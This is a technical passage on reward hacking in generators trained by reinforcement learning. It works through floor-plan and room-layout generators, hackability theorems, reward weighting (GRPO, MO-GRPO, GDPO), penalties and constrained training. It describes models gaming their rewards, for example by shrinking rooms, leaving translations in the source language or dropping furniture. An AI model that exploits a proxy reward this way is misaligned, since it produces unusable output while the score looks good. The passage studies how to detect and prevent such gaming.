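The theorem does not fit the connectivity reward. The score cannot go above 1, and correct connections use very little floor, so a full-size flat with the right doors is already optimal. The generator gains nothing more by shrinking the kitchen, and the exchange in the proof fails. The theorem therefore does not explain why the rooms shrank in the floor-plan experiment. Its severe case is also a poor match, because a room's area can't fall below zero and the worst outcome is a flat that nobody can use.

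The argument applies better if the scarce resource is the generator's accuracy instead of floor area. Getting both sizes and doors right is harder than getting only the doors right, so a generator with limited ability might give up the sizes. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) develops a similar idea from an economic model of employees with several tasks. It proves that, under five axioms that include limited resources, an optimised system puts too little effort into any quality its evaluation does not cover. It also derives an index that predicts, before deployment, which qualities will suffer and by how much. The index relies on a learned reward model whose structure is known and differentiable, meaning that its score changes smoothly enough to calculate slopes. A program that compares two room graphs has no such slopes, so a floor-plan designer could not use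 the index without adapting it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model helps more directly in deciding which missing requirement to add first. They define the sensitivity of a quality as the utility it adds per unit of resource in the current state. If the proxy includes the most sensitive qualities and the machine does not waste resources, small increases in the proxy also increase the person's utility. This holds only near the starting state, so the person has to revise the proxy as the state changes. If a flat's rooms have shrunk to the size of cupboards, extra floor area is worth far more than another correct door, so area should be added to the reward next.

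How bad the result is also depends on what it replaces. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, point out that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. In their model, catastrophic harm requires a highly capable optimiser. They also argue, in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), that a result can fall short of the best possible without being harmful, and that the threshold for harm should be what would have happened with no AI agent. For a layout generator, the reference model is a practical equivalent of that threshold. A trained generator that misses the ideal plan may still improve on the reference model, but one that draws kitchens the size of an A3 sheet is clearly worse.

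### How rarely a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask a broader question: can a proxy be such that raising it never lowers the true reward? They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the average scores under the two rewards. A policy here is a generator's complete set of output probabilities. If no such pair exists, the two rewards are unhackable.

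Ties are allowed under this definition, so the tiny flat might seem to pass. Consider a generator with only three possible outputs.

| Output | Connectivity reward | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Sound flat | 1 | 1 |
| Tiny flat | 1 | 0 |
| Unreadable text | 0 | 0 |

No two of these outputs are in opposite orders in the two columns. The connectivity reward is the same for the sound flat and the tiny one, and the user's value is the same for the tiny flat and the unreadable text. If each generator always gave the same output, the reward and the user's value would be an unhackable pair.

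But a generator can produce a mixture of outputs. If it draws the sound flat half the time and unreadable text the other half, it averages 0.5 for both connectivity and value. A generator that always draws the tiny flat averages 1 for connectivity and 0 for value. The useless generator therefore earns the higher connectivity reward, so the pair is hackable after all.

The main theorem generalises this. If the set of policies contains an open set (roughly, if the probabilities can vary a little in every direction), two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. This is because an average score is linear in the probabilities. The mixtures of the three outputs form a triangle, and within it the mixtures with equal average reward lie on parallel straight lines. If the lines for the two rewards run in different directions,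 a small step from any point inside the triangle can raise one reward and lower the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later derived the theorem from a more general theory, which compares the directions in which the two average scores rise.

Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds when we consider only policies that come close to the best proxy score, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

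Most of the theorem's assumptions suit a text-based layout generator. There are finitely many plans of limited length, and the text written so far can serve as the state that the theory requires. A language model gives every possible next token some probability, and the set of all policies that do this is open. But even a network with 70 billion parameters can represent only a small part of that set, so the theorem may not strictly cover the generators that training can reach. Skalse and colleagues only partly characterise infinite sets that contain no open set. The three-output example doesn't rely on the theorem, so the connectivity reward is still hackable for any generator that can come close to its two mixtures.

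A second theorem is more encouraging for a finite set of policies, such as ten saved versions of a generator. For any true reward, there is an unhackable proxy that is not constant and ranks the policies differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a small oversight in this theorem, which fails if all the policies lie on a single line, as they would if each were a mixture of the same two outputs. Any reward that changes along a line must either rise or fall throughout, so two such rewards rank the policies in either the same order or the opposite order. The corrected theorem guarantees only that a safe proxy exists, so a designer with ten versions of a generator would still have to compare them by hand.

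Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning robot example to support a rough rule that a reward can safely leave things out if together they matter less than any single thing it includes. In the example, a person values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A reward that covers the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. If it covers only the attic, the robot earns more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the person would prefer the other two. The connectivity reward fails this test because room sizes, daylight and a front door together matter far more than one correct connection.

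Their definition is deliberately strict, and they stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. An excellent layout with a low connectivity score is enough to make the pair hackable, even though it is harmless because training on connectivity is unlikely to lead the generator near it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard "clearly too restrictive" and proposes that a reasonable proxy is one that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead limits how long training runs, because true reward often rises at first and then falls as a proxy improves. If the designer can set an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, which measures how far they diverge, there is a safe point to stop training, though stopping there may give up some true reward.

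Correlation is the easiest of these ideas to try on floor plans. Architects could rate a few hundred plans from the reference model, and the reward designer could check how well the connectivity scores match the ratings. Shao found that Compatibility barely predicted which House-GAN++ plans would pass basic checks, which suggests that the match may be weak even before training starts.

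## Adding reward terms: what a weighted sum rules out

The obvious fix for the tiny flat is to score area as well as connections, as Lara and colleagues did with their total-area term. Whether such a fix works depends on the weights, how well the generator's full-size plans score, and exactly what the new term measures.

### When a second term outweighs the collapse

Give connectivity a weight of w and total area a weight of 1 − w. A plan with connectivity score c and area score a then earns

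R = wc + (1 − w)a.

A collapsed plan has perfect connections and almost no area, so it earns about w. A full-size plan earns more than that if wc + (1 − w)a > w, which rearranges to

w / (1 − w) < a / (1 − c).

Suppose the full-size plans average 0.6 for connectivity and 0.9 for area. The right-hand side is then 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25, so the collapsed plan scores higher only if w is above 0.69. With equal weights, the full-size plans average 0.75 and the collapsed plan scores 0.5.

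The break-even weight is a / (a + 1 − c), which rises with c. The table keeps the area score at 0.9.

| Connectivity score of full-size plans | Collapse wins if w is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 |

Area therefore needs more weight when the connections are hard to get right, for example early in training or in requests with many rooms. A weight that is high enough for five-room flats may be too low for eight-room ones.

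This comparison covers only complete collapse, but a generator can also shrink its rooms a little. If the request is for 50 square metres, cutting the plan from 50 to 45 lowers the area score by 0.1. With equal weights, the cut increases the total reward if the connectivity score rises by more than 0.1. With w at 0.8, the connectivity score only has to rise by more than 0.025. The area term discourages shrinking, but the generator will still shrink rooms when the weighted gain in connectivity is larger than the weighted loss in area.

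### What the total-area term still permits

Some degenerate solutions satisfy both terms. One is the version of the four-room flat with a living room of 47 square metres and three other rooms of 1 square metre each. Its total area is still 50 square metres, so it earns 1.0 for any value of w, and adjusting the weights can't rule it out. The request was for rooms of 20, 12, 10 and 8 square metres. The living room is therefore 135 per cent too large and the other rooms are 92, 90 and 88 per cent too small, which gives a mean per-room error of 101 per cent.

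A designer could instead score each room's area separately, using the same formula as for the total, and average the results. The 47-1-1-1 flat then gets 0.08 for area, and its reward with equal weights falls to 0.54.

But the average doesn't distinguish one terrible room from smaller errors in every room. If only the bathroom shrinks to 1 square metre and the other rooms are exactly right, the area score is 0.78. A flat in which every room is 22 per cent too small gets the same score, though most people would much rather live in it. Using the lowest room score instead of the average would give the first flat 0.125 and the second 0.78, but the generator would get no reward for improving any room except the worst.

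The reward also still doesn't measure room shape, so the bedroom stretched to 25 metres by 40 centimetres gets the full area score. Kakooee and Dillenburger (2024), in *Reimagining Space Layout Design through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, covered more of these cases two years before the floor-plan model that shrank its rooms. Their objective is to match the requested adjacencies, subject to a minimum area, a tolerance around the target area and a limit on proportions. The 47-1-1-1 flat would violate the area limits and the 25-metre bedroom the limit on proportions.

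A layout sometimes meets a requirement that no reward term covers. Kakooee and Dillenburger's agents tended to place rooms around the edge of the plan, where they can have windows, although the objective includes no daylight term. This was luck, and different terms might have pushed the rooms inwards.

Even when the reward includes a requirement, a good score elsewhere can make up for failing it. With equal weights, a flat with perfect connections and only half the requested area gets a total reward of 0.75, the same as the full-size plan with scores of 0.6 and 0.9. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, shows that GRPO can't distinguish outputs whose weighted sums are equal. A designer who watches only the total reward during training can't distinguish them either.

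### How one term comes to dominate

The weights in the formula aren't necessarily the ones that guide training. GRPO compares the layouts within a group, so a term matters only to the extent that it differs between them. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, work out the effect. If the terms are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between term i and the advantage is

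σᵢ / σ,

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that term, including its weight, and σ is the standard deviation of the total reward.

Suppose that, within a group of plans, the standard deviation is 0.25 for connectivity scores and 0.05 for area scores. Even with equal weights, the advantage has a correlation of 0.98 with connectivity and 0.20 with area, so the update mostly follows connectivity.

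A term dropping out is often harmless. Area scores vary little when the generator already gets the area right, and they start to vary again if some plans shrink. But a term also drops out when every plan in the group is equally bad. If all the plans cover 40 of the requested 50 square metres, each has an area score of 0.8, and subtracting the group mean leaves zero. The area term then can't move the generator back towards 50 until it happens to produce plans of different sizes.

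Ichihara and colleagues show the more harmful case in machine translation. They trained small language models on the sum of two scores, one for accuracy and one for readability. When Llama-3.2-3B translated from English into Japanese, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90, while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had learned to leave text in English, which scored very high on the Japanese readability measure.

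They attribute this to the larger variance of the readability score, but their example also points to a simpler problem. One English output scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy, while a Japanese translation of the same passage scored 0.40 and 0.69. The English text has the higher sum, 1.56 against 1.09, so GRPO correctly favored it under the given reward. With weights that sum to 1, the Japanese translation would win only if readability had a weight below 0.17. A second term prevents a degenerate solution only if it gives that solution a low score, and the accuracy score did not fall far enough for text in the wrong language.

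Their remedy, MO-GRPO, normalises each term within the group before adding them:

A = Σᵢ (Rᵢ − mean of Rᵢ) / (standard deviation of Rᵢ).

If K terms are uncorrelated, each then has the same correlation with the advantage, 1/√K. The table gives the results for Llama translating into Chinese. Ichihara and colleagues also tried repairing the readability score by adding a large deduction for any output that a language detector did not identify as Chinese. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, judged how often each model's translations beat those of the untrained model.

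| Method | Not in Chinese | Win rate | Not in Chinese, repaired score | Win rate, repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Before training, 14.7 per cent of outputs were not in Chinese. With the original score, MO-GRPO, which rebalances the reward terms, avoided this failure and GRPO did not. Adding the missing requirement to the score let plain GRPO do about as well as MO-GRPO had done without it. Adding the requirement is also easier to explain than rebalancing the terms, but MO-GRPO is more useful against failures that the designer has not yet found.

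Each score can also be normalised with a mean and variance fixed in advance, instead of within each group. Ichihara and colleagues tried this in the Japanese task, using older data to set the values, and saw no reward hacking. They conclude that a reasonable scale is what matters. A floor-plan designer could set the scale by scoring a few thousand plans from the reference model and dividing each term by its typical spread.

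Giving rewards equal influence can also leave a model almost unchanged. In a test on following general instructions, one reward favoured long answers and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. MO-GRPO barely changed the scores of Qwen, another small language model, which went from 5.55 to 5.51 on the first reward and from 0.42 to 0.44 on the second. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when two important rewards conflict, but a designer who wanted an improvement might disagree. The researchers tested only equal weights, and their realistic tasks had two rewards each.

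### Separate normalisation and the designer's weights

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same per-term normalisation for a different reason, which is that GRPO discards information about how many requirements an output meets. Suppose two outputs are scored on two pass-or-fail rewards, and the first output fails both. GRPO gives the second output an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one test or both. Normalising each reward before summing gives it an advantage of 0.71 for one pass and 1.41 for two. GDPO also lets the designer weight the normalised terms, and it rescales the sum across the whole training batch to keep the updates stable.

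The terms can still cancel each other. Suppose two of three flats have the right connections and the wrong area, and the third has the right area and the wrong connections. Each flat passes one test, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. With equal weights, GDPO does too, because the normalised scores for the two tests are exact opposites, although Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages in a case like this.

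GDPO improved results in practice. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, with rewards for correct calls and correct format. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 32.8 per cent with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted outputs was 80.7 per cent with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. Removing only the division by the standard deviation from GRPO worked much worse, and none of the model's outputs were correctly formatted.

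Their mathematics experiment is more relevant to collapsing floor plans, because one of its rewards was much easier to earn than the other. A 7-billion-parameter model was rewarded separately for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens. Its length score was almost perfect early in training, while its accuracy dropped at first. The table gives the results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. In the last two rows, the model earned the length reward only if its answer was also correct.

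| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Both ordinary sums left the model less accurate than before training, though much more concise. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely affected how often the model exceeded the length limit on AIME. Liu and colleagues saw a clear effect only at 0.25. A designer who adjusts a weight slightly and sees no change could wrongly conclude that the weight doesn't matter.

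Making one reward depend on the other worked better. For floor plans, the designer could award the connectivity score only when the area score passes a threshold. The collapsed flat would earn almost nothing, whatever the weights, because good connections could no longer compensate for missing area. But the 47-1-1-1 flat would still pass if the threshold applied to total area.

Normalising each term separately also creates a distortion. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that GDPO in effect divides each weight by the term's standard deviation on that prompt. In the example, where the standard deviations are 0.25 for connectivity and 0.05 for area, a difference in area score counts five times as much as an equal difference in connectivity score. If every plan in a group is within half a square metre of the requested area, those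 trivial differences in area influence the update about as much as differences in connectivity do. The effect is small for pass-or-fail rewards, whose standard deviations are similar whenever they vary at all, but area scores are continuous.

A total-area score and a per-room area score will usually rise and fall together, so adding them counts much of the same variation twice. Olaleye and colleagues tried removing the correlation between such terms before adding them. With three or four rewards, their method earned a higher training reward than GDPO in all ten paired runs, by just under 4 per cent. Accuracy on held-out tasks did not improve, and with four rewards it was 0.03 lower. In a mathematics task where two rewards were nearly identical, the correction gave one of them a negative weight, and that reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training.

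*CorrGRPO* (2026) uses correlations more cautiously. When combined with GDPO, it multiplies the whole advantage by one factor, which changes the size of the update but not the balance between the terms. *CorrGRPO* claims that the two methods are compatible, not that combining them is always better.

None of these methods adds a requirement that the designer left out. With any of them, the 47-1-1-1 flat would score the maximum on the connectivity and total-area terms.

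### What happens when room-scene designers change the terms

Generators of furnished rooms commonly combine several reward terms, and their designers choose the weights in different ways. Vo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, set five weights by experiment, including 4 for relations between objects and 0.35 for objects outside the room. *Learning an Interior Layout Policy in a Domain Specific Language Action Space* (2026) takes a plain average of five rewards. *Text-Driven 3D Indoor Scene Synthesis in Non-Manhattan Environments* (2026) includes a term for the share of required keywords that appear in the output, regardless of where the furniture stands.

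To learn what a term contributes, a researcher has to change it and leave everything else alone. Zhen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *3D-Layout-R1*, did this with a model that rearranges objects according to written instructions. Their reward is

r = IoU + λ₁ × collision score + λ₂ × format score.

Intersection over union (IoU) is the volume shared by an object's box and its target box, divided by the total volume the two boxes cover. The collision score is 1 minus the ratio of colliding pairs to objects. The format score measures whether a program can read the answer.

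Zhen and colleagues removed one reward term at a time. The full-reward scores match those of their Qwen3-8B model on a task of sorting objects by shape and height, so the first row gives that model's scores before reinforcement learning.

| Reward | IoU | Collision score | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.635 | 0.854 | 0.513 |
| All three terms | 0.924 | 1.000 | 0.145 |
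| No collision term | 0.919 | 0.981 | 0.153 |
| No format term | 0.819 | 1.000 | 0.274 |
| No IoU term | 0.415 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Without the IoU term, the model learned to avoid every collision but placed objects almost twice as far from their targets as before reinforcement learning. This is the clearest room-scene evidence that training can damage a quality the reward omits. However, collisions became rarer even without a collision term, because the target arrangements keep the objects apart. A requirement may not need its own term if another term already implies it.

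The IoU term works so well partly because each instruction has a nearly unique correct answer. Many different plans can satisfy a request for a four-room flat, so comparing the output with just one of them would penalise other good plans.

In Zhen and colleagues' formula, the IoU term is an average over the objects in the model's answer, so leaving out a badly placed object would raise the score. They don't report that this happened. In a different system, described in *Orchestrating Spatial Semantics via a Zone-Graph Paradigm for Intricate Indoor Scene Generation* (2026), reinforcement learning reduced collisions, but the average number of objects per scene also fell from 30.96 to 21.35. The paper discusses this under reward hacking and describes the scenes as "cleaner yet less expressive". Leaving out furniture is an easy way to avoid collisions, so a collision term probably needs a second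 term that checks whether the requested furniture is there.

*Direct Numerical Layout Generation for 3D Indoor Scene Synthesis via Spatial Reasoning* (Ran, Li et al., 2025) compares no reward, one overall score and a structured reward. Its system, DirectLayout, writes furniture positions as numbers. For the overall score, GPT-4o rated each layout from 1 to 100. For the structured reward, two models checked every object against seven criteria, including its size, orientation and distance from other objects. The paper uses DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) rather than GRPO. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs.

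| Reward | Objects out of bounds | Objects colliding | Position score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 16.8% | 64.5 |
| One overall score | 13.6% | 11.9% | 68.0 |
| Structured reward | 8.7% | 6.3% | 72.0 |

The structured reward clearly produced better rooms, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of having more terms. The new reward also added a second evaluator, replaced ratings with yes-or-no checks and changed how the scores were combined. Any of these could explain part of the improvement. The geometric results are more convincing than the position score, because GPT-4o supplied both that score and part of the training reward.

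Ran and colleagues also weight their criteria in almost the opposite way to Ichihara and colleagues, giving more weight to the criteria that vary most among the layouts for a prompt. If two layouts score 1 and 0.5 on one criterion, and 1 and 0.9 on another, their formula gives the first criterion about forty times the weight of the second. This helps separate good layouts from bad ones, but a criterion that nearly every layout fails to the same degree has almost no influence.

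The floor-plan experiment doesn't isolate the effect of its area term either, because Lara and colleagues don't report a version of the final run with only that term removed.

Programming offers a cleaner test of adding a reward term. Liu and colleagues trained a model with rewards for passing tests and for short correct programs, then repeated the training with an extra reward for code that runs without errors. On the CodeContests benchmark, the extra term cut GDPO's error rate from 13.2 to 2.5 per cent, while the pass rate barely changed, from 65.8 to 65.6. On Taco, a second benchmark, errors fell from 36.2 to 28.0 per cent, but the pass rate also fell, from 48.4 to 45.1. The extra term improved what it measured on both benchmarks, but on Taco it did so partly by sacrificing correctness, the main goal.

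## Penalties and their weights

A penalty is an amount subtracted from the reward in proportion to how far a layout breaks a constraint. Unlike a term in a weighted sum, it is zero for every layout that satisfies the constraint, so the generator gains nothing by satisfying it by a wider margin. The designer has to choose both the constraint and the weight, λ, which sets how much reward is lost per unit of violation.

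### A penalty for missing floor area

Take the four-room flat again, with its request for 50 square metres, and suppose the designer charges λ times the shortfall below 90 per cent of the requested area. If c is a plan's connectivity score and a is its area as a fraction of the request, the reward is

R = c − λ max(0, 0.9 − a).

The collapsed plan has perfect connections and 1 per cent of the area, so it earns 1 − 0.89λ. An honest full-size plan with a connectivity score of 0.6 pays no penalty and earns 0.6. The honest plan therefore wins once

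λ > 0.4 / 0.89 ≈ 0.45.

As with the weighted sum, the threshold depends on how well the generator connects its full-size plans. λ must exceed 0.79 if the plans score 0.3, but only 0.11 if they score 0.9.

A weight just above 0.45 prevents complete collapse but not moderate shrinkage. The first 5 square metres of shrinkage, down to 45, carry no penalty. Shrinking the flat from 45 to 40 square metres adds a penalty of 0.045, so the total reward still rises if connectivity improves by 0.05. If smaller rooms improve connectivity even slightly, the generator will probably settle at 45 square metres or a little below.

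The penalty also applies only to plans that are too small. A plan of 100 square metres incurs no penalty, so the generator could enlarge rooms freely if that made them easier to connect. A second penalty above 110 per cent of the requested area would prevent this, but a designer who has only seen rooms shrink may not think of it. Neither penalty would apply to the flat with rooms of 47, 1, 1 and 1 square metres, because its total area is correct.

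If λ is very large, the generator's best policy can be to change little. Suppose its usual plans score 0.6 for connectivity and a bolder rearrangement would score 0.9. One rearrangement in five leaves gaps that reduce the area to 60 per cent, a shortfall of 0.3. The average penalty for rearranging is then 0.06λ and the average gain is 0.3, so rearranging raises the average reward only if λ is below 5. Above that, the generator does better by keeping its usual plans, and it has less chance to learn to rearrange rooms without gaps.

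One way to find the upper limit for a penalty's weight is to measure how much the penalty lowers the average return. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a sweep of fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000. The limit is the largest tested weight up to which the average return stays above 75 per cent of its unpenalised level. A floor-plan designer could run the same sweep and track the connectivity score.

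### A reward that made layouts grow

In *Rethinking Floorplan Generation with Space Syntax*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an area penalty on its own, changing its weight while keeping the main reward and the length of training fixed. Their generator's layouts became too large, unlike those of the generator that shrank its rooms.

Their reward comes from space syntax, an architectural theory about how the arrangement of spaces affects their use. Its central measure, integration, describes how accessible a space is from all the others. A program splits each room into rectangles, links the rectangles within a room and those joined by a door, and counts the steps from each rectangle to every other. If MD is the mean number of steps from one space and n is the number of spaces, then

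RA = 2(MD − 1) / (n − 2) and integration = Dₙ / RA,

where Dₙ is a constant that makes layouts with different numbers of spaces comparable.

In an example flat of five rectangular rooms, the living room opens into the kitchen, the study and the bedroom, and the bathroom opens off the bedroom. The constant for five spaces is 0.352.

| Room | Steps to the other four | Mean | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
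| Living room | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1.25 | 2.11 |
| Bedroom | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.50 | 1.06 |
| Kitchen or study | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2.00 | 0.53 |
| Bathroom | 1, 2, 3, 3 | 2.25 | 0.42 |

The living room's integration value is about 1.06 higher than that of the next most integrated room. Jiang and colleagues found that public rooms, such as living and dining rooms, were typically the most integrated in four collections of real homes from 15 countries. *HouseDiffusion*'s plans reproduced this order, but the living room's typical lead over the next room was 46 per cent smaller than in RPLAN. Jiang and colleagues therefore rewarded the generator for increasing that lead.

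When trained on this reward alone, the generator raised the living room's lead by expanding its layouts, which made the plans less realistic. Presumably a larger living room can reach more doors directly. In rendered images, the plans covered on average 1.38 times the area of the real plans for the same requests, up from about 0.95 before training, and 5.9 per cent touched the edge of the image, up from 0.1 per cent.

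Jiang and colleagues added a one-sided penalty called AreaGuard. The full reward for a valid plan is

R = 8 × (living room's lead) − λ max(0, A − q) / s,

where A is the plan's area in pixels. They set q and s from the untrained generator's own plans. The threshold q, about 22,134 pixels, is the area that 90 per cent of those plans stay below, and s, about 3,622 pixels, is the spread of the middle half. With λ at 4, a plan that exceeds the threshold by s loses 4 points, which cancels 0.5 of integration lead.

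This penalty would have no effect on the tiny flat, whose area is far below q. It penalizes expansion because this reward encouraged it.

If a space connects directly to every other space, its mean depth is 1 and the integration formula divides by zero, so the program assigns it an integration of zero. In the original four-room flat, with one rectangle per room, the living room would therefore score lowest despite being the most central. This should be rarer in larger plans, where rooms often split into several rectangles.

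The other oddity is that every invalid plan scores exactly −1. With λ at 4, a valid plan whose living room has no lead scores lower than that once it exceeds the area threshold by about 906 pixels, so a heavy penalty could in principle teach the generator to produce invalid plans. The share of valid plans rose in the final test, so there is no sign that this happened.

### What the weight changed

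The next table compares three weights after ten rounds of training. The design measure, Integration Profile Distance (IPD), compares the typical integration of public, private, service and outdoor spaces with that in 20,348 real eight-room plans. A lower IPD is better. The last column gives the rendered area relative to that of the real plans.

| Penalty weight | FID | Compatibility | IPD | Relative area |
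|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.55 | 2.583 | 0.0830 | 1.380 |
| 2 | 8.91 | 2.118 | 0.0827 | 1.028 |
| 4 | 8.59 | 2.062 | 0.0858 | 0.994 |

In similar tests before training, the generator scored about 8.6 for FID and 2.5 for Compatibility. A weight of 2 removed most of the damage to realism and left IPD almost unchanged, so the expansion had earned reward without contributing much to the design. Doubling the weight to 4 improved FID much less and made IPD slightly worse. The repeated measurements of FID and Compatibility come from resampling plans, not retraining the generator, so the small differences between weights 2 and 4 are less reliable than the large one between 0 and 2.

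Adding another design reward didn't have the same effect. Jiang and colleagues also rewarded plans whose integration scores resembled those of RPLAN plans. Together, the two rewards improved IPD to 0.0807, but FID rose to 21.47. Both rewards measured integration, so neither discouraged expansion.

Ten rounds of training make a weight of 2 look sufficient, but longer training changes that impression. These scores come from separate validation requests.

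| Penalty weight | Rounds | FID | Compatibility | IPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 8.6 | 2.21 | 0.0842 |
| 2 | 19 | 12.3 | 2.64 | 0.0778 |
| 2 | 30 | 19.1 | 3.34 | 0.0835 |
| 4 | 10 | 8.2 | 2.18 | 0.0843 |
| 4 | 20 | 9.4 | 2.58 | 0.0835 |

At a weight of 2, IPD improved until round 19 and then got worse, while FID rose throughout. By round 30, FID was about as high as it had been after ten rounds with no penalty. FID alone doesn't distinguish renewed expansion of the layouts from some other fault. The scores for weight 4 stop at round 20 with FID still rising, so the heavier penalty may only have delayed the same drift. A designer who tunes a weight on a short run should check it again over a full training run.

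### The final test and the two judges

Jiang and colleagues set limits of 9.5 for FID and 2.8 for Compatibility to choose a version. They based these on 15 evaluations of the untrained generator, in three batches, from which they calculated how high its scores might go through sampling variation alone. These limits replaced earlier ones after the training runs, but this did not change which version they selected. Four of the nine saved versions passed, and the one with the lowest IPD used a weight of 4 and 20 rounds of training.

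The choice is sensitive to the limits. An FID limit of 9.0 would have led to the version from round 15, and a limit of 10.1 to a version with weight 2. The round 15 version had almost the same IPD as the selected one (0.0839 against 0.0835) and a clearly better FID of 8.5.

The FID limit also does not measure expansion directly. Jiang and colleagues replaced some of the untrained generator's plans with expanded ones and recalculated FID. The untrained generator's plans had been slightly too small, so replacing 15 per cent of them moved the average size closer to that of real plans, yet FID rose to between 9.1 and 9.3. Tracking size as well as FID is safer if size is the concern.

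The final test used 5,000 new eight-room requests, while the training requests had at most seven rooms. The FID and Compatibility scores come from a separate set of 1,000.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPD | 0.1111 | 0.0811 | None |
| FID | 7.80 | 9.09 | 9.5 |
| Compatibility | 2.54 | 2.57 | 2.8 |
| Usable plans | 94.5% | 96.5% | None |

IPD fell by 27 per cent. Both quality scores stayed within their limits, but FID was noticeably worse than before training. The limits allow this because they cover the variation across several sets of requests. With a tighter limit, the weight-4 version from round 10 would have kept about 90 per cent of the improvement in the distribution of the living room's lead, a related design measure.

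A real-estate designer and an architecture student, neither involved in the project, compared 50 pairs of plans. The generator produced both plans in each pair from the same request, one before training and one after. Without knowing which was which, the judges chose the plan more suitable for everyday use. The designer preferred the trained generator's plan in 34 of 41 definite choices (83 per cent), and the student did so in 28 of 42 (67 per cent).

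Jiang and colleagues chose the pairs to cover large and small changes in the living room's lead, so the percentages don't estimate preferences over all the generator's plans. The comparison also doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, since neither judge saw plans from a generator trained without it. Still, it suggests the training improved something people care about. Even among the 22 pairs in which the trained generator's plan had more connection errors, the designer preferred that plan in 15 of 18 definite choices and the student in 12 of 17.

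### Letting training set the weight

A designer can set a limit on how often or how badly the generator breaks a constraint and let λ adjust during training, instead of testing several values of λ. This is called constrained reinforcement learning, and λ is then a Lagrange multiplier, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls "a learned price of constraint violation".

Let J_R be the generator's average reward, J_C its average cost, such as the share of plans that are too small, and d the limit on that cost. The aim is to make J_R as high as possible while J_C ≤ d. Training alternates between two updates. The generator learns to raise J_R − λJ_C, and the multiplier follows the rule

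λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η is a step size. If the generator exceeds the limit, λ rises. If it stays below the limit, λ falls, though never below zero.

Suppose the designer allows 5 per cent of flats to have less than 90 per cent of the requested area. Each such flat has λ subtracted from its reward, where λ starts at zero and is updated with a step size of 0.5. A collapsed plan scores 1 − λ and a non-collapsed plan scores 0.6, so the collapsed plan scores lower once λ exceeds 0.4. The percentages are invented.

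| Round | Plans that are too small | λ after the round | Reward for a collapsed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 35% | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 3% | 0.64 | 0.36 |

The designer did not have to calculate the threshold of 0.4. The multiplier λ overshot it because λ kept rising while the generator was still adjusting.

This delay can cause repeated swings. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a fixed generator, the optimal multiplier jumps between its two extremes as the cost crosses the limit, even if the cost is measured exactly, and proposes a smoother response. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) offers a more responsive update rule and warns that large multipliers can destabilise learning by forcing aggressive updates.

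*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) rejects the moving multiplier and argues for a fixed one-sided penalty, much like AreaGuard. One of its objections is that the usual guarantees apply only to an average over training, but a designer releases a single version. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the moving multiplier and addresses this weakness with a method whose final version provably converges.

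### Constrained training with several rewards

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) made early use of multipliers to combine several rewards for a language model. They trained GPT-2, already an old model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. They evaluated the model by averaging several other measures of text quality and diversity.

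When they trained on either reward alone, the evaluation score rose at first and then fell as the reward kept increasing. They call the turning point a proxy point. They fitted a surface to the results of these runs to estimate the best combination of the two rewards. The surface's highest point differed from the two separate proxy points, and they attribute the difference to the correlation between the rewards.

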